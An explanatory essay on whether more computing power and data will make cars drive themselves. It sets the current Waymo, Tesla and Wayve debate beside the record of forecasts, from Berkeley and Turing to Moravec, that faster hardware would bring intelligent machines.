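# Will more computing power and data make cars drive themselves? The debate, and the record of predictions that faster hardware would bring intelligent machines

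## What is being claimed when people say that more computing power will be enough?

A self-driving car uses a computer to steer, accelerate and brake, based on input from cameras and other sensors. The companies that build such cars agree that the software must learn much of the task from data, but they disagree about whether that learning will be enough. Some engineers expect larger models, faster chips and more recorded driving to produce a car that is safe without a driver. Others expect these to help a great deal but think engineers will have to add something else.

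People have made similar arguments about machine intelligence in general since the late 1940s. Researchers predicted, sometimes naming a year, that intelligent machines would follow once computers were fast enough or had enough memory. Many of those years have passed, so anyone can check the predictions, and they are the closest thing to a track record for the current argument about cars.

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. In an August 2026 interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, restated the company's position that better AI alone does not make it safe to run driverless cars in large numbers. Waymo had tried pure "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor readings into driving commands, and found that they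 did not meet its safety standard.

Tesla, the London start-up Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are all building end-to-end systems. Wayve has raised $2.8 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). In September Mercedes-Benz agreed to put Wayve's software into its cars, according to Lambert's *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars within 2 years* (2026). Tesla's head of AI told investors in October that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year", according to Lambert's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026). Axios judged that Waymo's experience strengthens its argument but doesn't settle the debate, and noted that the safety standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour Waymo, as the company with the longest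 record.

### The gap between supervised and driverless driving

SAE, the engineers' standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Most of the argument concerns the gap between Level 2 and Level 4. *Levels of Automation*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines the levels. At Level 2, the system continuously helps with both steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road and is fully responsible. At Level 3, the car drives, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system is fully responsible within limited service areas, and the people in the car are passengers. Level 5 removes the limits on place and conditions. NHTSA says every vehicle on sale in the United States still needs the driver's full attention. Waymo's taxis are Level 4, but the public can only ride in them, not buy them.

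The levels describe who has which job, not how well the car drives. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), for example, treats someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on as a driver who is neglecting the role. So a Level 2 car may go for months without a mistake, and a Level 4 car may drive badly. A company moves a car from Level 2 to Level 4 by taking over the driver's responsibility, which it can do safely only if the car's serious failures are rare enough.

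Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, proposes to measure how rare failures are by the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs without one, and to start from the figure for human drivers. Human drivers set a high standard. NHTSA estimated 1.10 deaths for every 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2025, or one death in about 91 million miles.

Drivers cannot judge reliability of this order from their own driving. If a car fails seriously once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives it for an hour a day will wait, on average, almost three years for the first failure, and will reasonably tell friends that the car drives itself. But a fleet of 10,000 such cars, each on the road for an hour a day with nobody watching, will average ten serious failures a day. If the cars failed once in 10 million hours, the same fleet would have one failure in about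 1,000 days.

Mobileye works with carmakers to a target of ten million hours between failures for "eyes-off" driving, counting critical interventions as failures, according to Mobileye's *Autonomous Decisions*. At 30 miles an hour, that is 300 million miles. Mobileye's chief executive put Tesla's system at 5 to 10 hours between failures in January 2025, in a talk summarised in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. That estimate comes from a competitor and is nearly two years old, so it is weak evidence of how Tesla's cars perform today, but it does give an idea of the size of the problem. The target is a million times 10 hours, and even if the estimate was a hundred times too harsh, a factor of ten thousand remains.

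### One network or a chain of stages

Engineers first built driving software as a chain of separate stages, a design called "modular". One program finds the pedestrians, cars and traffic lights in the sensor data. Another predicts where each road user will go, a third plans a path, and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. When the car brakes for no reason, an engineer can find the mistake by checking what each stage passed to the next. But any information one stage leaves out is lost to all the later ones. If the first program records only a pedestrian's position and speed, the planner can't take into account that the pedestrian was looking at a phone.

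An end-to-end system does the whole job with one trained network. A common way to train it is imitation learning, in which engineers adjust the network until the path it produces matches what human drivers did in recordings. Engineers don't have to decide in advance which facts about a pedestrian are worth passing on, but they find it much harder to work out why the car did what it did. Mobileye, which favours engineered systems, argues that a pure end-to-end system can reduce its variance (roughly, how erratically it behaves because of the particular data it was trained on) only through more data. That is a rival's view, but it connects the choice of design to the argument about scale, since a system with less structure built in by hand needs more data and computing power.

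Real systems lie along a range between these designs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company replaced many small models with a few large ones. In training, corrections pass through the whole system. But the system also produces a readable list of objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Both camps therefore rely on large trained networks.

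### What "computing power" includes

The phrase covers several resources, and a company can have plenty of one while running short of another.

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to build a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Training happens in a data centre before the model goes into any car, and a company can get more compute by renting more machines or running them for longer. Onboard compute is how much calculation the car's own computer can do while the car is driving. That computer has to finish each round of calculation in a fraction of a second, within tight limits on price, heat and electrical power, and it stays the same after the car is sold unless someone replaces it.

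A company can use more computing power in training to make up for some of the limits of the computer in the car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do, a method called distillation. The student fits in the car and drives better than a model of its size otherwise would.

Memory size limits how many parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained network, the computer can hold. Memory bandwidth is how much data the chip can move to and from memory each second, and it can be the tighter limit. Suppose a network takes up 5 gigabytes, and the car has to read all of it from memory for each of ten decisions a second. The chip then needs a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes a second. HW3, the computer in about 4 million Teslas from roughly 2019 to 2023, has a published bandwidth of 68 gigabytes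 a second, so the network should run. But in December 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that HW3's effective bandwidth was only about an eighth of that of its successor, AI4, although the design had called for a third. An eighth of AI4's published figure is 28 gigabytes a second, according to *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. At that bandwidth the network in the example could not make ten decisions a second, and faster arithmetic would not help because the chip would still be waiting for memory.

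Recorded data differs from computing power because its value depends on what happened in front of the car. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 447,000 hours of driving, which the Waymo researchers filtered for variety because a model learns very little from another hour on an empty motorway. Who was in charge during the recording may also matter. Tesla trains on data from customers' cars whose drivers remain legally responsible, as Electrek points out, while Waymo maintains that nothing can replace miles with no human in control.

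### Scaling laws and Moore's law

When researchers train larger models on more data, the error tends to fall along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that curve. Baniodeh and colleagues used this one:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

Here C is the training compute, and L(C) is the model's error at that level of compute, measured here by how badly it predicts the recorded movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The positive number a sets the size of the error that compute can reduce, and the negative exponent b sets how quickly that error shrinks as C grows. L∞ is the irreducible error, which remains however large C becomes.

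In an invented example where b is −0.1, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible part of the error by 2^−0.1, or about 0.93, which cuts it by about 7%. Halving that part takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the compute. If the reducible part starts at 1.0 and L∞ is 0.5, the total error is 1.5 at first, 1.0 after a thousandfold increase in compute and 0.75 after another, and it never falls below 0.5 however much compute is added.

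The constant matters because it could have different causes. If L∞ measures only the part of traffic that is unpredictable, no model of any size could do better from the same information. But the constant may also come from having too few recordings, or from details lost before they reached the model. In that case better data or better sensing would lower it, and more compute would not. Baniodeh and colleagues found that a curve with a constant fitted their measurements much better than one without, but they did not settle what causes it.

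A car can be safe even if the constant is large, because a careful driver does not have to predict whether a child will run into the road, only to slow down in case. A small average error does not guarantee safety either, since a model could improve on 999,999 ordinary moments and get worse on the millionth, where the crash happens, while its average error still fell. Waymo can therefore claim, as it does in *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, that more data and compute predictably improve driving models, and also deny that they are a shortcut to a driverless car.

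A scaling law relates error to compute, and Moore's law loosely relates compute to time. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and in 1975 he revised the expected period to about two years. At that rate, the number doubles ten times in 20 years, a factor of 1,024, so a chip that had a million transistors would be replaced by one with about a billion. The "law" is a pattern in what the industry achieved, and it describes the number of transistors, though for decades speed rose too. With b at −0.1, as above, 20 years of Moore's law would halve the reducible error if compute grew in step with transistor counts. A company that doesn't want to wait can buy a thousand times as many chips for its data centre, but it cannot put them in the car.

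### Three claims in one sentence

People who say that more computing power will be enough may mean any of these:

- More hardware is necessary. Below some level of compute and memory, no program will do the job.
- More hardware is sufficient. With the methods engineers already have, more compute, and data to go with it, will close the gap.
- Hardware gives the date. Anyone who can work out when computers will reach a given level knows when the ability will arrive.

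The other two claims don't follow from the claim that faster hardware is necessary. Suppose the smallest program able to drive safely needs 100 trillion operations a second, and car computers reach this speed in 2020. Nobody can have a safe driverless car before then, so the hardware is necessary. But nobody has one in 2020 either, because nobody has found the training method that produces the program. A computer ten times as fast would only run the existing, unsafe program ten times as fast. If researchers find the method in 2031, a forecaster who knew the exact speed required and the exact trend in chips, and so predicted driverless cars for 2020, would have been eleven years early.

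The date in such a forecast can also be too late. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less compute, could cut the requirement to 10 trillion operations a second, and the car might then arrive before the forecast date. In practice, nobody knows in advance how much compute will be required. For machine intelligence in general, forecasters have often taken the figure from estimates of how much calculation a human brain does.

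The claim about dates could be right even if more computing power is not enough by itself. Faster machines let researchers try more ideas, and if researchers reliably found the missing method within a few years of getting the hardware, one could still predict the date from the hardware. An argument that intelligence takes more than speed therefore doesn't refute a dated forecast, which has to be checked against what happened.

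Hardly anyone disputes that a self-driving car needs a good deal of computing power, so the debate is mostly about whether more of it would be enough. How fast failures fall as compute grows matters as much as whether they fall. Suppose that serious failures fell in proportion to C^−0.5, where C is compute, with no floor below which they could not go. Making them a million times rarer would take a trillion times the compute, which is about 40 doublings, or 80 years at the pace of Moore's law. More compute would be enough in principle, but it would take too long for any carmaker to plan around.

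## What did researchers before 1975 expect faster computers to bring?

Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, and by the end of the decade people were predicting that such machines would think. The forecasters reasoned in different ways, though later writers often quote their predictions together as one run of failures. A few reasoned from hardware, such as a computer's speed, its storage, or the number of parts it would need to match a brain. Most of those whose failed predictions became famous reasoned from recent progress in writing programs, which they expected to continue.

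### Forecasts that began with the hardware

Edmund Berkeley, who had spent ten months at Harvard's computing laboratory, published a book for general readers in 1949 about the "mechanical brains" of the day and the machines that might follow. He expected an automatic stenographer, an automatic translator and a "psychological trainer" for treating neuroses. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AI: great expectations* (1988), cited the book as an early example of expectations that exceeded what the machines could do. ENIAC, an early American electronic computer, could do 500 multiplications of ten-digit numbers a second, and according to Brooks, Berkeley reasoned that a machine that fast at arithmetic should be able to do other mental work.

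Speed impressed Berkeley, but he argued for the stenographer mainly by listing its parts. It would need microphones, a memory holding the 40 or so sounds of English, the rules of spelling, an electric typewriter, and a control to decide when a sound was close enough to one in memory. The microphones and typewriters already existed. The control was the hard part, because nobody knew how to make a machine recognise the same word from two different speakers, and faster multiplication would not have solved that problem. The trainer, too, would do less than a psychiatrist. It would show films, ask questions that a physician had prepared, and choose the next question from the patient's answers. Berkeley gave no year for any of the three.

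In a 2025 commentary on the old column, Brooks counted the stenographer and the translator as achieved, but not the psychiatrist. According to Brooks, a ten-cent microprocessor now multiplies about 100,000 times as fast as the large computers of 1949, and the machines that transcribe and translate are about a million times faster than that microprocessor. Those machines are therefore about 100 billion times as fast as the 1949 computers, performing some 50 trillion multiplications a second against ENIAC's 500. Smaller machines might do the job, but nothing Berkeley knew suggested a figure near this. Brooks called Berkeley "directionally right" but thought he had no real way of knowing if or when such machines would come.

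The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, a computer with storage for about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of correctly telling the two apart after five minutes.

Turing based his storage figure of a billion binary digits on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15. He leaned towards the low end, supposed that most of the space held visual impressions, and thought the higher kinds of thinking used only a small fraction. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about half of what he reckoned the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. The computer he was using at Manchester held about 165,000 digits, so he was asking for some 6,000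 times as much. He did not ask for more speed, because parts of existing machines already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he thought that margin was probably enough.

Turing expected engineers to supply the storage and said that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He could write about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate a billion digits would take a million days, or roughly fifty years for sixty people, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker way, and suggested writing a simple program like a child's mind and then teaching it. He treated a certain amount of hardware as necessary but not sufficient. He gave no rate of growth in storage and did not calculate his date from one, and he presented the whole prediction as a conjecture.

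I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, estimated what an ultraintelligent machine would cost. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He wrote that at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, simulating every neuron in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, he thought, one that cost twice as much would probably be ultraintelligent. But he doubted that anyone would pay that much. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more to the world, and Good did not expect backers to put up more than a thousandth of that, or £100 million.

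Good was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, which would make their components about a million times faster than the brain's. But he thought an intelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", with a very large artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, because a computer of the usual design did one thing at a time while the brain's neurons work together. By his figures the human cortex has five billion neurons, so even if each component could do the work of a million neurons by taking them in turn, keeping up with the cortex would take 5,000 components working side by side. That ignores the thousands of connections each neuron has. Good allowed that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations, since neurons are unreliable and the brain may use many of them to guard against failure.

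Good wrote only that such a machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. He was more specific elsewhere, according to Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date moved about fifteen years later over those eleven years. Of the three men, he came closest to a forecast based on hardware, but he did not derive his dates from his costs by estimating when a neuron would become cheap enough.

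### Forecasts that began with programs

The best-known failed predictions were based on existing programs rather than on the prospect of faster computers. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics found beautiful. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus collected these predictions in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, and compared them with the programs they were based on.

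One of those programs was the Logic Theorist, which Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work of mathematical logic. In 1958 the three men wrote that reaching the predicted abilities would take "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. They may have assumed that computers would get faster, but they extrapolated the performance of programs, which soon stopped improving at the same rate. In October 1960 their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. When the ten years ended in 1967, no computer was close to winning the chess championship.

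Simon made his other famous forecast in 1960, though people often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. He wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that the surrounding passage is more careful. Simon was asking which jobs people would still hold, and he expected them to keep their greatest advantage in work in rough, irregular surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment. He was still wrong about what machines would be able to do, but he did not expect them to take over all work by 1980.

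Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". His forecast, too, was based on programs that played games and learned to play them, handled abstract mathematics, or dealt with ordinary language. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but the report is doubtful. Minsky denied saying it, and others the reporter had interviewed complained of invented quotations.

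Brooks has admitted to a similar exaggeration. In a 1988 column, he wrote that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that people would stop programming by 1963 and simply talk to neural networks in English. When he reread the paper, by Bernard Widrow, he found a milder claim with no such deadline. Widrow had connected a network with 102 adjustable weights to an IBM computer, planned one with 1,500, and hoped for a new type of computer that people would teach instead of program. He still expected too much from a small machine. Brooks estimates that the language models that now answer in English needed decades of research and more than a billion times as many weights as Widrow proposed.

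John McCarthy, who founded the artificial intelligence project at Stanford, thought computers were already fast enough but the ideas were missing, and he later defended this view in a written reply to the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1977 he told a reporter that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similarly said in the early 1960s that components were shrinking so quickly that the hardware would probably be ready if somebody solved the theoretical problem. But he said nobody would know how to connect ten billion circuit elements, his figure for the brain's neurons, even if they had them.

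Most researchers expected slower progress than the optimists did. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The question did not cover their reasons.

Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions are good evidence that early success with a program is a poor guide to how soon further success will follow. They are not evidence against forecasting from hardware, because neither man forecast that way. Hardware forecasting has hardly any record before 1975, good or bad, because Berkeley gave no dates and neither Turing nor Good calculated his dates from a trend.

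### The objection from combinatorial explosion

Some critics thought faster machines would help much less than people expected. Many early programs worked by search. To choose a chess move, a program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on, then picks the move that leads to the best position it can find. The number of positions multiplies at every step, which is known as the combinatorial explosion. Dreyfus called it "exponential growth".

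A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves. Looking one step ahead, where a step is one move by one player, means examining 35 positions. Two steps mean 35 × 35, or 1,225, three mean 42,875, and four mean about 1.5 million. Suppose a computer has time for exactly that many, so that it looks four steps ahead. Now replace it with one that is 1,000 times faster. The extra depth is the power to which 35 must be raised to give 1,000:

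log 1000 / log 35 = 1.94

With a computer a thousand times faster, the program can search only about two steps further ahead. If computer speed kept pace with Moore's law, the program would gain about one step per decade.

Programmers knew this, and tried to avoid the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb for ignoring unpromising moves. Dreyfus replied that nobody had found adequate ones for chess, because every heuristic in use either excluded some good moves or left too many to examine. Programs had done better at draughts because captures are forced and pieces block one another, so a program could follow some lines for as many as twenty moves.

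Dreyfus thought human chess players got round the problem by noticing what mattered before they searched, not by searching faster. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves said that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus quoted a player who first noticed an undefended rook and only then worked through the possible moves. He called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out", and argued that programs did only the second. In other kinds of problem too, he saw programs do well on the simple cases and stall on the rest. He wrote that calling success on the simple cases progress towards intelligence was like climbing a tree and claiming to be on the way to the moon. He thought the harder kinds of intelligent behaviour would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer.

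Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. But he thought Dreyfus's wording was careless, because Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when his argument covered only computers as they were programmed at the time. An argument against searching through options one by one does not rule out a digital computer that learns to notice what is important.

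The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) brought the objection to the Science Research Council, which funded British university research. James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, had surveyed artificial intelligence for the council. He found respectable progress in automation and in computer models of the nervous system, but he was more disappointed by the work meant to join the two, which he labelled "building robots". He named the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the disappointments. The report badly damaged the field's standing in Britain for almost a decade. McCarthy remarked in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the subject and cited no specific papers.

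Lighthill applied the argument to stored knowledge as well as to moves in a game. Suppose a program has to check every group of three facts in its memory to see whether they combine into something useful. With 100 facts there are 161,700 groups, and with 1,000 facts there are about 166 million. Ten times as many facts require about a thousand times as many checks, so a larger memory could make the program slower without making it more intelligent.

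The reply is that the number of options is not fixed. Turing had seen this in 1950, when he wrote that the rules of logic allow a very large number of steps at each stage of an argument, and that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. Sometimes a better method removes most of the search. A program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in less than five minutes, without heuristics, because it used a systematic procedure suited to that kind of logic. But as Shannon noted, not every problem has such a procedure, and finding one takes a deep understanding of the problem.

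Chess programs can skip much of the search without losing any accuracy. If a program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move would lose a rook to one reply, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies. This method, called alpha–beta pruning, cuts the effective number of options at each step to about its square root, from 35 to about 6, when the program examines moves in the best order. Learned knowledge could cut it further, if a program could use past games to identify the few moves worth examining. The last row below assumes three options, which is an invented figure.

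| Options at each step | Steps ahead with 1.5 million positions | Further steps from a computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 6.3 |

Cutting the options from 35 to 6 gives this program as much extra depth on the old computer as a millionfold increase in speed would have given it without the better method. It also doubles the depth gained from each later increase in speed.

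A program that uses learned knowledge to discard moves may discard the right one. Alpha–beta pruning does not carry this risk, so Dreyfus's complaint still applies to the learned approach. If a program keeps the right move 95% of the time at each step, it has only about a 51% chance of keeping it through all of 13 steps. The knowledge therefore has to be very good, and in 1965 nobody knew how to get it for chess. Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which improved by learning and beat a former Connecticut champion, showed that this was possible in an easier game.

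Chess programs later gained a great deal from speed, with the help of better search, so the combinatorial explosion doesn't prove that faster hardware is useless. But it makes progress hard to forecast from the hardware trend. Someone who knew in 1965 that computers would be a thousand times faster in 20 years could not have told from that whether a program would search two steps further or six.

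## How did Hans Moravec get from brain size and chip prices to a date?

Hans Moravec calculated a date for intelligent machines from the falling price of hardware, which neither Turing nor Good had done. He started in the 1970s as a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford and kept revising the calculation for about thirty years, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University. In every version he estimated how much calculation a brain does, worked out how far existing computers fell short, and used the price trend to find when a fast enough machine would be affordable.

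### A computer too slow to see

At Stanford, Moravec was writing a program that used a television camera to steer a vehicle around obstacles. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, ran at just under 1 MIPS. Moravec explained in his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) that the program spent several minutes on each picture. He often had to spend hours processing tens of pictures before he could tell whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have made the program 10 or 100 times slower, so he could not reasonably try them. He was almost certain, for example, that the program would do better if it took pictures more often than every two feet.

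The PDP-10 was short of memory too. Its main memory held about 9.4 million bits. A picture of a million points, at eight bits a point, would have filled 85% of it, leaving only 15% for the program. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a short history of his own forecasts, Moravec (2004) recalled that the laboratory needed enormously more speed and memory.

### The first estimate

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared the PDP-10 computer with the human nervous system in two ways, starting with vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he assumed that the eye sends the brain a million-point picture ten times a second. From the thickness of the visual part of the brain, he estimated that it performs about a thousand simple operations on each picture, such as finding edges. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds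 for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program would not have to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

His other method covered the whole brain and counted how many different states it could move into. If each of 40 billion neurons can switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, the brain produces 40 trillion bits a second. By the same measure, the PDP-10 produced about 8.5 million. The ratio is nearly five million, though Moravec gave it as "about a million". A million PDP-10s, at roughly a million operations a second each, would do 10^12 operations a second.

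In 1976 the parts for a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000 if ordered in quantity. A million dollars therefore bought the parts for a thousand of them. Moravec wanted the equivalent of a million such computers for the same money, so the price had to fall by a factor of 1,000.

The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years. At that rate a thousandfold drop would take 15 years, but Moravec expected it to take ten. He thought manufacturers would soon put microprocessors into stoves, televisions and cars, and that this mass market would cut prices a hundredfold in the first five years. So his date, about 1986, depended on prices falling faster than the trend he had plotted.

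His starting price was also optimistic. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the price of 1 MIPS as about $10,000 in a mid-1980s workstation, falling to $1,000 only in 1990, in a cheap personal computer. The comparison is rough, because those prices are for complete computers and his 1976 price was for parts, but it suggests that his price was about fourteen years too early.

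### The retina calculation

In the mid-1980s Moravec replaced his first method with one based on the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because scientists understood it better than almost any other nervous tissue, and because robot vision programs already did similar work. He first published the new estimate in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and revised it in the 1998 paper, which gives the fullest version.

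A human retina has about 100 million neurons in a patch less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. It sends signals to the brain along a million fibres, and each fibre reports an edge or a movement in one small part of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes:

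100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1,000,000,000 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much calculation for its size, then matching all of it takes:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100,000,000 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second

Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and he assumed that each stores one byte. That comes to 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS. Computers had kept to about the same ratio throughout their history. He took the agreement as a sign that his figures were sound, but it is weak evidence because the figure of one byte per synapse was a guess.

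To get a date, Moravec asked when a machine of 100 million MIPS would cost $1,000. Personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS in 1997, according to his *Power and Presence* (1998), a summary of a chapter in his next book. They had to become a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Starting from 1997, 20 doublings would end in 2017 if each took a year, in 2027 if each took 18 months, and in 2037 if each took two years. Moravec wrote that the hardware would appear in the 2020s and reach home computers before 2030.

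Moravec's date depended as much on the price he chose as on the trend. Supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars could already do a few million MIPS in 1998, and he expected the machines of 2008 to be more than powerful enough. But he saw no reason to use a $20 million computer to make one artificial human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Getting the same power from a $1,000 machine, at 1/20,000 of the price, would take about 14 more doublings of computing power per dollar, or 14 to 21 years at the two faster rates.

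The journal also printed an exchange between Moravec and his readers, *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). One reader, David Villa, thought an expensive first machine might be worth building to prove it was possible, or because it could help design cheaper ones. Moravec replied that such a machine would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that nobody with the money saw enough need for it. He was happy to keep working patiently towards "AI around 2020".

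### How the estimate, the machine and the date moved

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that if prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The table compares his forecasts with what he remembered of them in 2004.

| Text | Operations a second to match the brain | Machine | Date | As he recalled it in 2004 |
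|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 essay | about 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million of processors | about 1986 | 10^12, for a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
| 1978 revision | unchanged | unchanged | about 1988 | by the end of the 1970s, a supercomputer in about 20 years |
| 1988 book | 10^13 | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 | not mentioned |
| 1988 book | 10^13 | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 | a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
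| 1998 paper | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s | by about 2030 |

The largest difference is in the cost of the first machine. Moravec remembered proposing an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, but in the 1976 essay he asked for only $1 million. A million small computers would have cost $1 billion at 1976 prices, so the effort he remembered is closer in scale to buying them all at once. He also dated his first write-up to 1974, so he may have been recalling an earlier draft.

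Moravec's 1988 estimate is hard to reproduce from his account of it. He recalled scaling up from the retina to the brain by the number of neurons and getting 10^13. But the 1998 paper lists 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, a ratio of 1,000, which would give 10^12. Either he used different counts in 1988 or he did something other than count neurons.

Between the 1976 essay and the 1988 book, Moravec's date for an expensive machine slipped by up to 24 years. His date for a cheap one slipped by about 27 years. In the 1978 revision, he had expected human equivalence at about the price of a pocket calculator by around 2003, 15 years after the first machine. Although he made the requirement ten times larger between 1988 and 1998, the date barely moved because prices had begun to fall faster.

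### Does the retina stand for the rest of the brain?

Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, doubted that it does. The retina is highly optimised and has a regular, flat structure, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more calculation in the same space. He also thought Moravec should have compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. By Sandberg's figures, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, not 100,000. He concluded that the estimate of 100 million MIPS might be 10 or 100 times too small, but the smaller ratio would instead make it too large. The requirement would fall to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

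Sandberg also made an estimate that didn't use the retina. He assumed that the cortex works in columns of about 100 neurons, with 10^14 links between columns, and that each link carries about 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that comes to 10^16 instructions a second, or 10 billion MIPS, which is 100 times Moravec's figure.

Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He defended using volume by arguing that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same energy and material, so brains should get the most calculation out of each unit of volume. His estimate would be too high if the retina is unusually dense in calculation because vision matters so much, and too low if it is less efficient than the rest of the brain because it has to be transparent.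 He also rejected counting the signals between neurons, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful calculation. That was a fair reply to Sandberg, but the same objection applies to Moravec's own 1976 method, which measured the brain by how often its neurons could switch.

These estimates range from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, a factor of 10,000. Because the trend is exponential, the highest estimate is only a little over 13 doublings above the lowest. That puts their dates about 13 years apart if computing power doubles every year, 20 years apart if it doubles every 18 months, and 27 if it doubles every two years. A tenfold error moves the date by only three to seven years. Moravec could therefore be badly wrong about the brain's computing power and still name roughly the right decade for the hardware, provided that prices kept falling.

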